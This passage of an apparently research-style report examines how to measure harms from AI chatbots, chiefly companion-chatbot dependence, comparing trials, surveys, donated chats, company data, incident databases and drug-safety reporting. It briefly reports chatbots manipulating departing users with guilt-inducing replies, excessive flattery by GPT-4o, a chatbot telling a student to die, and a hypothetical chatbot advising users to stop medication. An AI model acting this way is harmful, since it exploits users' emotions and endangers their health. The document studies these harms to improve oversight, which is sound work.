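Experiments can also measure manipulation that users don't notice. When people say goodbye, researchers can randomly give half of them a guilt-inducing reply and the other half a neutral one, then count how many keep talking. If 30% stay after the first and 10% after the second, the guilt-inducing reply kept about 20 more in every 100 people in the chat, whether or not they noticed the tactic. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* includes experiments on replies to departing users. A few extra messages after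 a goodbye don't amount to dependence, and showing that these replies lead to dependence would require exposing users to them repeatedly over weeks or months.

### Surveys and donated chats

Surveys can reach companion users who never post. For *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,131 American adults who used Character.AI. (This is not the team that studied Replika screenshots.) Of those surveyed, 11.8% chose companionship as their main reason for using chatbots, but 51.0% described the chatbot with words such as "friend" or "partner". The estimated share of people who use a chatbot as a companion can therefore vary more than fourfold within one survey, depending on the question.

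In this survey, people who used chatbots mainly for companionship reported lower wellbeing, especially if they used them intensively or disclosed a lot about themselves. *CompanionBench* counts deeper disclosure as a success for the chatbot. The two results are compatible, because unhappy people may have more to confide and may get real support when they do. The survey also found that people with fewer close contacts were more likely to seek companionship from a chatbot, so they may have been unhappy before they started.

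In the same study, 237 people also donated 4,664 chat sessions. In *From Reliance to Overreliance*, Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for harm in another set of donated chats. Of 303 adult users of Replika and Character.AI in an earlier survey, 167 had agreed to share chats. Nguyen and colleagues excluded 37 people who had sent only screenshots, and then transcripts that were only storytelling, which left 114 transcripts from 110 people.

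The researchers kept overreliance separate from harm. They listed 14 behaviours related to emotional overreliance, such as treating the chatbot's judgment as an authority on one's feelings, and 35 kinds of harm. Three to five people read each transcript. They counted an outcome as harm only when the conversation linked it to the chatbot, so a user's sadness about a divorce didn't count just because the user mentioned it.

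At least one overreliance behaviour appeared in 72 transcripts (63.2%), and harm appeared in 12 (10.5%). The first figure is less alarming than it sounds because the most widespread behaviour, treating the chatbot as a genuine companion, is to be expected on a companion app. It appeared in 58 transcripts. Only 9.8% of users' messages contained any of the 14 behaviours, and five transcripts contained 61% of those messages.

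The researchers then tested whether three open-weight language models could detect the 14 behaviours. For 12 of them, at least one setup passed the researchers' threshold, which was based on F1, a score that combines precision and recall. The best setup for emotional dependence had an F1 of 0.78. But a fifth of the messages in each test set showed the behaviour, compared with 178 of 12,726 user messages (1.4%) in the full collection.

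Precision could be much lower in the full collection than in the test. Suppose precision and recall were both 0.78 in the test. In 500 messages, 100 of which showed dependence, the detector would find 78 and wrongly flag 22 of the other 400, or 5.5%. At the same rates, it would find about 139 of the 178 messages showing dependence in the full collection and wrongly flag about 690 others, so only about one flag in six would be correct. The true precision may be higher, because the test deliberately included difficult examples, or lower, because the researchers chose the best of many setups using the same data.

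No setup detected the other two behaviours, which were feeling no need to talk to other people and returning to the chatbot compulsively. Both are among the behaviours closest to dependence, but compulsive return appeared only once in the collection. A transcript may show that someone came back at 3 a.m., but not that they had promised themselves to stop or had an exam in the morning. People describe these things in forums. Donated chats can also cover short periods. Among the 63 people whose chats had usable dates, the average history covered 92 days, but half covered a few hours or less.

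### What companies can see

Companies can study users who would never post, answer a survey or donate a chat. In *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) ran automated classifiers on more than 3 million ChatGPT conversations. They compared a random sample of advanced voice mode users with the mode's heaviest users, meaning anyone who ranked in the top 1,000 on at least one day. They also followed about 6,000 heavy users for three months and collected 4,076 survey responses.

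Most people in the samples used ChatGPT in fairly neutral or practical ways, and a small group accounted for a disproportionate share of the emotional conversations. An average across all users can hide such a group. Researchers who study forums are likely to find members of the group, but they can't tell from the posts what share of users it makes up.

The study has a denominator, but the main analysis covers English conversations in one voice mode, so its results don't describe everyone who uses ChatGPT. The classifiers can flag a conversation as "potentially dependent" based on its text, but they can't detect whether the person has stopped meeting friends. The survey helped by including questions about life outside the chat, although users chose whether to answer it.

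Diel and colleagues report that OpenAI has also estimated that more than a million ChatGPT users, about 0.15%, show signs of severe mental distress, including suicidal thoughts and delusions. A classifier that wrongly flagged one user in 667 would produce the whole 0.15% even if nobody was in distress. It could also miss many people who are in distress but don't mention it to ChatGPT. Outsiders can't tell how large either error is, because they can't sample and label the conversations themselves.

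*Who's in Charge?* counts potentially distorting conversations with Claude, which comes closer to measuring a loss of autonomy than counting emotional messages does. But a conversation rarely shows whether the user later acted on the chatbot's advice or regretted doing so.

Companies could do much more with their data. When OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o, it could have compared each person's use before and after, including that of people who never complained. It could also randomly give some users a version that encourages breaks and measure whether they sleep or socialise more than other users. Outsiders would learn the results only if the company published them.

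### Dependence across the sources

Estimates of dependence vary widely. In one study of 1,000 chatbot users cited by Diel and colleagues, 76% had light to moderate dependence according to a questionnaire. In the MIT and OpenAI trial, the average dependence score after a week was 1.45 on a scale from 1 to 5. Emotional dependence appeared in 16 of the 114 donated chat transcripts (14%), close to the two forum figures of about 14%.

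These numbers measure different things. The questionnaire's 76% includes light dependence. The code applied to the donated chats covers seeking comfort or emotional support from the chatbot, which people can do without finding it hard to stop or losing sleep. The forum figures cover posts about dependence by people who chose to write. Neither the match at 14% nor the gap between 14% and 76% shows much about how many people are dependent.

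The sources agree more closely on what dependence looks like. The clearest example is guilt, which Laestadius and colleagues found in older posts about Replika. In the chats from 2023 to 2025 that Nguyen and colleagues read, one user told a companion that they felt guilty about not making enough time for it. The same user was sad that it no longer sent gifts and poems, much like the people who posted about losing GPT-4o. In OpenAI's survey, the heaviest voice users were slightly more likely than others to say that a change in ChatGPT's voice or personality would upset them. Because the pattern also appears in private chats and a company survey, forum culture can't explain it.

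Some apparent conflicts come from differences in study design. Phang and colleagues found that most of their emotional signals were three to ten times as common in voice conversations as in text, yet voice users in the trial were less dependent than text users once the researchers adjusted for time spent. People on the live service choose voice, perhaps because they want a more personal conversation, whereas the researchers assigned it in the trial. Similarly, heavier use went with more loneliness in the trial but with higher wellbeing in the Character.AI survey. The trial measured minutes with ChatGPT, while the survey measured intensity of use with a scale adapted from one about Facebook. Among survey respondents who wanted companionship, more intense use went with lower wellbeing.

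The disagreement over cause may be more substantial. Many forum writers believe that a chatbot harmed their mental health. But Diel and colleagues report that a study that measured 3,843 adolescents twice found that anxiety and depression predicted later dependence on chatbots, while dependence did not predict later anxiety and depression. This is evidence against a large effect on the average teenager, but it doesn't rule out serious harm to a few people, who could include the forum writers. If dependence made 1% of the group worse by a full standard deviation, the group's average would move by only 0.01 standard deviations, which is less than the usual sampling error for a group of that size (about 0.016).

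The table compares the sources as researchers have used them so far.

| Source | What researchers observe | Denominator | Time span | Evidence of cause | Speed | Independence from companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forum posts and reviews | What people choose to tell about the chatbot and their lives | No count of users | Usually one post, which may look back over months | Weak | Days to weeks | High, but Reddit and the app stores control access |
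| Model tests | Replies to prepared messages or simulated users | All test conversations | 1 to 20 turns in most tests | Strong for what changes a reply, none for harm to people | Days after a release | High, though language models from the same companies often do the scoring |
| Trials | Changes in people after random assignment | Everyone assigned | Four weeks in the two trials above | Strong for whatever the researchers assign at random | Months to years | Varies; OpenAI staff helped run one |
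| Surveys | People's answers about their use and wellbeing | Everyone who answered | Usually one moment | Weak | Months | High |
| Donated chats | Both sides of private conversations | Everyone who donated | Hours to more than a year | Weak | Months | High |
| Company data | Signs in the conversations of many users | All users or a defined group | Three months in OpenAI's study of heavy users | Weak, unless the company assigns versions at random | Fast inside the company, but it decides when to publish | Low |

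## Comparison with incident databases and official reporting

People who post on forums describe their own experiences, whereas most cases in an incident database (a public catalogue of AI failures and harms) come from news reports. The two sources therefore tend to contain different harms.

### How cases reach the databases

The AI Incident Database depends on people who send in reports. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A simple classification of AI incident trajectories*, counted 1,460 incidents and 5,866 submissions there. 123 named contributors had sent 4,932 of the submissions (84%), so what a fairly small group reads affects what the database covers. Most submissions are news articles, but some are academic papers, legal filings or social media posts. Editors review them and, under the database's editorial guide, usually add a later article about the same event to the existing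 incident as another report.

The AIAAIC Repository, which covers incidents and controversies involving AI and algorithms, also accepts submissions from the public, according to *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026). The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a more automated monitor. It takes groups of related articles from a news service, and language models sort them into incidents, hazards (events that could plausibly have led to harm) and unrelated news. Mengesha and colleagues counted 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards in the monitor. It groups articles only within a four-day window, so a death and a lawsuit over it months later may appear as two incidents.

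*Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) merged the three databases and removed duplicates, leaving 9,001 incidents from January 2016 to September 2026. Of these, 6,129 (68%) appeared only in the OECD monitor, so a count of AI incidents depends heavily on whether it includes that monitor.

### Six filters between a harm and a database

Mengesha and colleagues list six filters a case must pass to reach a database. The last column of the table applies these filters to a hypothetical case of a teenager who stops seeing friends because of a companion chatbot.

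| Filter | What has to happen | How the teenager's case could drop out |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Someone can notice the harm | The parents see only a quiet child |
| Attribution | Someone recognises that AI played a part | A doctor blames depression |
| Recording | A record exists and survives | The teenager deletes the app and the chats |
| Disclosure and reporting | The record reaches someone who reports it | The family keeps it private |
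| Capture | The database picks up the report | The only report is a Reddit post |
| Scope | The case fits the database's definition | There is no single event to describe |

Differences at each filter compound. If a kind of harm has a 90% chance of passing each of the six filters, about 53% of cases reach the database (0.9^6), compared with about 1.6% if the chance is 50%.

Incident databases most easily capture sudden, dramatic harms to English speakers, especially when AI is clearly responsible. In November 2024, for example, Google's Gemini chatbot told a student to die. Dependence on a chatbot is gradual, less dramatic and harder to attribute to AI. It also fits poorly with the AI Incident Database's definition of an incident, which *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (McGregor, Paeth and Lam, 2022) describes as "eventy" because it requires a harm or near harm to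 occur in an event. Dependence that grows over months may have no such event until someone dies or files a lawsuit.

Mengesha and colleagues tried to use the databases to find out how many Americans who use chatbots for emotional support receive replies that encourage, or fail to discourage, suicidal thoughts or self-harm. Matching incidents rose from two in 2024 to 17 in 2025 in the AI Incident Database, and from eight to 55 in the OECD monitor. They estimated that the number of people using chatbots for emotional support grew from 64 million to 88 million. Because incidents grew much faster than use, they classified the harm as "escalating".

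The evidence for that label is weak. The estimates of use come from surveys about using ChatGPT for learning and entertainment, not emotional support. Greater press attention could also have raised the share of cases that became news. The OECD entries covered between 9 and 17 harmed people for 2024 and between 100,000 and a million for 2025. A jump that large probably comes from news about a company-wide estimate, not from individual cases. The researchers rated their confidence in the rise in harm as low to medium.

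### 1,331 incidents involving children

In *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026) coded 1,331 incidents in which AI plausibly harmed someone under 18 or created a credible risk of doing so. Of these, 1,143 came from the OECD monitor, 141 from AIAAIC and 47 from the AI Incident Database. They gave each incident at most one code for harm to an individual and one for the main failure that led to it. The table shows some of the individual harms.

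| Harm to the child | Incidents | Share of all 1,331 |
|---|---|---|
| Sexualisation | 316 | 23.7% |
| Sexual exploitation | 131 | 9.8% |
| Addiction or compulsive use | 79 | 5.9% |
| Self-harm | 69 | 5.2% |
| Deteriorating health | 66 | 5.0% |
| Emotional distress | 36 | 2.7% |

The main failure in 146 incidents (11%) was overreliance or misleading human-like design, but only 49 of these had a psychological harm code. One reason is that the researchers coded the reported outcome. For example, a 14-year-old who had a relationship with a Character.AI character for months died by suicide, and they coded the harm as loss of life, so the case is among the 146 but not among the 79 coded as addiction.

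Some of the 79 cases may also have nothing to do with chatbots, because the study covers all kinds of AI, including the algorithms that choose videos on TikTok. The codebook also has a separate harm type for overreliance and dependency. So the 5.9% can't be read as the share of incidents that involve dependence on a chatbot.

Two team members coded the incidents independently and settled their disagreements afterwards. On a random sample of 150 incidents, their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (similar to kappa), was 0.73 for harm categories and 0.67 for failures. By convention, researchers draw firm conclusions only above 0.80, so Jiao and colleagues call their findings about failures provisional. The 0.73 applies to broad categories such as psychological harm and doesn't measure how reliably the coders recognised addiction. When a report didn't confirm that harm had occurred,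 the coders could flag a plausible worst case, and their agreement on those flags was lower (a kappa of 0.58).

Jiao and colleagues warn that their corpus undercounts harms that build up slowly, such as dependence and subtle persuasion. They also point out that it contains no child's own account, because every entry comes through a journalist, litigant, regulator or platform.

### Why the shares are not comparable

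In two of the forum studies, about 14% of posts concerned dependence, while 5.9% of these incidents concerned addiction. This difference doesn't show that dependence is less common than forums suggest, because a post is one person's account, while an incident can affect one child or thousands. Posts can also have several codes, and the forum studies cover only people who write about chatbots.

The filters alone could produce a much larger gap. Suppose that in one year 10,000 children become dependent on chatbots and 500 become the subjects of fake nude images. If a database records one in 1,000 of the dependence cases and one in ten of the fake-image cases, it will contain 10 incidents of dependence and 50 of fake images. Dependence will account for 17% of the recorded incidents but 95% of the affected children.

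A harm's share of incidents also depends on how many other incidents are in the database. If the number of sexualisation incidents in the study doubled and all other counts stayed the same, the share for addiction would fall from 5.9% to 4.8%.

Incident databases cover people who would almost certainly not appear in a chatbot forum. In 2023, students in Almendralejo, Spain, used an app to make fake nude images of female classmates, who had never used the app and so had no reason to discuss it in a user community. Databases also record deaths, and the lawsuits that follow may reveal chat histories or company documents.

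Forums reveal more than incident databases do about ordinary trouble that never becomes news, such as reinstalling an app after every deletion or feeling guilty about neglecting a Replika. They also show what helped people stop using a chatbot and what they valued about it. Shaffer Shane and colleagues argue that databases also miss many of the incidents involving AI agents that people report on X.

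### How drug regulators use voluntary reports

Drug regulators have a similar problem. Trials are often too small to find rare side effects, so regulators also collect voluntary reports from doctors and patients once a drug is on sale. This monitoring is called pharmacovigilance. However, *The Adverse Drug Reactions from Patient Reports in Social Media Project* cites an estimate that, on average, at most 5% of serious drug reactions are reported.

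Regulators can't calculate how common a side effect is from such reports, so they treat unusual patterns as signals to investigate. One measure is the proportional reporting ratio:

ratio = share of reports about this drug that mention the side effect / the same share for all other drugs

Suppose muscle pain is mentioned in 50 of 1,000 reports about one drug (5%) and in 1,000 of 100,000 reports about other drugs (1%), a ratio of 5. This ratio gives regulators a reason to look at the individual cases and at other evidence, such as trials and medical records. It doesn't mean that people who take the drug are five times as likely to have muscle pain, because a newspaper story may have led them to report it.

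WEB-RADR, a large European project that ran from 2014 to 2017, tested whether social media could reveal side effects in the same way. *Assessment of the Utility of Social Media for Broad-Ranging Statistical Signal Detection* (Caster, Dietrich and colleagues, 2018) compared Twitter and Facebook posts about 75 drugs with reports in VigiBase, the World Health Organization's database of suspected side effects. Both the posts and the reports dated from March 2012 to March 2015. The posts covered two sets of drugs, with 4.3 million for one and 2.0 million for the other.

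The researchers used 200 signals that experts had already validated and 62 changes to US drug labels. They measured how well each source separated real side effects from other combinations of drug and symptom, using the area under the curve, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance.

| | Twitter and Facebook | VigiBase |
|---|---|---|
| Score on the validated signals | 0.47 to 0.53 | 0.64 to 0.69 |
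| Score on the label changes | 0.48 to 0.53 | 0.55 to 0.67 |
| Validated signals found early, at best | 31 of 200 (16%) | 66 of 200 (33%) |
| Label changes found early, at best | 4 of 62 (6%) | 17 of 62 (27%) |

Even with millions of posts, social media did no better than chance at detecting the signals. VigiBase did better but still missed most of them before their official dates. Caster and colleagues concluded that they could not recommend broad statistical searches of social media at the expense of other safety monitoring.

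The result may reflect the limits of the software as much as the content of the posts. *The Value of Social Media Analysis for Adverse Events Detection and Pharmacovigilance*, a review of 60 studies, criticises the project for finding side effects mainly by matching strings of text. The reviewers call this method extremely basic even for its time and think it severely weakens the conclusion. A current language model would recognise far more descriptions of a symptom, but it couldn't find experiences that people never posted.

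Caster and colleagues' result may not apply to specialised health forums, because they searched Twitter and Facebook, where most people are writing about something other than their medicines. WEB-RADR's *IMI1 Final Project Report* identifies a few "hot spots" where even general social media might help, including skin discomfort, drug tolerance and elevated mood, all of which patients can notice without a medical test.

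Forum posts and official reports also differ in the severity of the harm they describe. Duh, Cremieux and colleagues (2016), in *Can social media data lead to earlier detection of drug‐related adverse events?*, compared reviews on a patient website with reports to the American regulator. For pain linked to the cholesterol drug atorvastatin, 2.5% of the reviews described a serious event, against 38.2% of the official reports. The reviewers were also about ten years younger on average.

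### What carries over to chatbots

The basic approach suits chatbots well because researchers can treat posts as signals and compare products by the share of reports that mention a particular problem. Dependence on a chatbot resembles the WEB-RADR hot spots because users notice it directly, and companion subreddits are closer to specialised health forums than to Twitter. The difference in severity probably applies to chatbots too, with everyday problems appearing on forums and deaths in incident databases.

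WEB-RADR's main comparison, in which social media did worse than VigiBase, applies less well to chatbots because they have no equivalent database. The realistic alternative to forum posts is often a database compiled from the news, which is weakest at capturing harms that develop slowly. The poor results for drugs are therefore a warning against counting posts automatically, but they don't show that researchers should ignore posts about chatbots.

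Every tablet of a drug contains the same substance, but a company can update a chatbot overnight, and two users may get very different replies from the same version. A report about a chatbot is therefore much less useful without a date, and ideally it also includes a version number. However, the chatbot company may still have the whole conversation, while a drug company has no such record of what a tablet did to a patient.

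A dedicated reporting form would address some of these problems. WEB-RADR built an app for reporting drug side effects, and the reports it collected were close in clinical quality to conventional ones. A form for chatbots could ask for the user's age, the relevant dates and permission to retrieve the conversation. But people would have to know about the form, and in Europe the WEB-RADR app brought in few reports compared with other routes.

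### Reporting duties in Europe and the United States

The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents to national authorities, and providers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risks to report them to the EU's AI Office. Mengesha and colleagues point out that nobody is required to combine or publish these reports, and that the definition of a serious incident leaves out many harms. The Act's list of high-risk uses does not include companion chatbots as such, so a case of dependence on one would probably not be reported to an authority under these rules.

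California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in 2027, apply only to a few developers of the most advanced models. Both laws cover catastrophic harm, security breaches and loss of control over a model.

Another California law, SB 243, applies specifically to companion chatbots. As signed in October 2025, it requires operators to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. From July 2027, they must also report each year how many times they referred users to crisis services. A rise in that number will be hard to interpret, because it could mean that more users are in crisis or that a company has become better at noticing them. The number also won't include people whose sleep or friendships suffer but who don't mention suicide.

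American companies listed on a stock exchange must also tell investors about material risks. Allmendinger and colleagues compared 1,901 incidents with the filings of the companies involved. In half of the incidents, the company had not disclosed that type of risk beforehand and did not disclose it in its next filing. Companies themselves reported fewer than 2% of the incidents. Because the filings are meant for investors, a harm to users may not appear in them until it threatens to cost the company money.

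Regulators can use public complaints without waiting for a company to report. When the Italian data protection authority ordered Replika to suspend its service in February 2023, it cited app store reviews in which users complained of sexually inappropriate content. This was a sensible use of reviews, because they supported an urgent look at the product and the authority then established the violations behind its 2025 fine with other evidence, about data processing and age checks.

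### From a cluster of posts to a warning

If researchers find 40 posts from the past two weeks reporting that a companion chatbot told someone to stop taking prescribed medication, they should first define the question they want to answer. Mengesha and colleagues recommend specifying who is at risk, what exposes them to it, what counts as a harmful event and over what period. Here the question could be how many of the people who mention prescribed medication to this chatbot in a given month are told to stop taking it.

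The researchers next verify the posts by reading each one with its comments and looking for jokes, role-play and attempts to provoke the chatbot. They also ask the writers for the full conversations, if the community's rules and their own ethics approval allow it. Suppose 31 of the 40 posts remain, and three writers supply full conversations.

Removing duplicates may shrink the cluster further. If the 31 posts come from 24 accounts, and four of those accounts only reposted someone else's screenshot, there are 20 separate cases. The AI Incident Database's rule is useful here because a second post about the same event adds evidence without adding to the count of events.

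The researchers then look for the same behaviour in other sources, such as app store reviews, other forums, incident databases and reports from doctors. They have to check where each report came from, because a newspaper article based on the Reddit posts and a database entry citing that article add no independent evidence. *Monitoring Adverse Drug Events in Web Forums* describes the reverse order in medicine, where forum posts can reinforce a signal that regulators have already found in official reports.

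Reproducing the behaviour can provide much stronger evidence. The researchers could run 200 test conversations in which a simulated user mentions an antidepressant, in varied wording taken from the verified cases. If the chatbot advises stopping in 12 of them, the behaviour is real and fairly easy to trigger. If it never does, the true rate in such conversations could still be as high as about 1.5%, and the company may already have changed the model. The researchers would therefore do best to run the tests and save the results before contacting the company.

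The company that runs a chatbot can answer questions about an incident that outsiders can't. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) recommends that investigators ask for activity logs, documentation of the system and access to it, and information about any tools it uses. For a companion chatbot, the most useful items would be the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model) and the dates of updates. In May 2025, xAI's Grok chatbot began to bring up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. xAI attributed this to a change in the system prompt, which users could not see.

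A company may not know the cause either. When GPT-4o became too flattering in April 2025, OpenAI could only suggest that several training changes had combined to cause it. Researchers should set a deadline for a reply, and a short one if people could be in danger, so that a slow company can't delay a warning indefinitely.

The warning should give a separate confidence level for each claim. Mengesha and colleagues rate an estimate as high confidence if it comes directly from an authoritative source, medium if researchers derive it from indirect data, and low if it depends on expert judgement. When the evidence can't support even a rough estimate, they recommend giving none and reporting that as a finding. Their scale is for estimating trends, but the same approach works for a warning:

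| Claim | Evidence in the example | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| The chatbot tells some users to stop taking medication | 20 separate cases, three full conversations and 12 of 200 tests | High |
| Some users have come to harm | Two writers say they stopped their medication and became ill | Medium |
| A recent update caused the behaviour | The first posts appeared a day after the update, and the company has not replied | Low |
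| A particular share of users is affected | Nobody outside the company knows how many users mention medication | No estimate |

How much confidence researchers need before they publish depends on the harm that waiting could cause. Bad medication advice can kill someone, so they could reasonably warn the public once they have verified a few cases and reproduced the behaviour. For a milder problem, such as a chatbot that has become annoyingly clingy, they can wait for the company's answer. In both cases, researchers should include the date and the chatbot version they tested in the warning, and correct it if later evidence changes any of the ratings.
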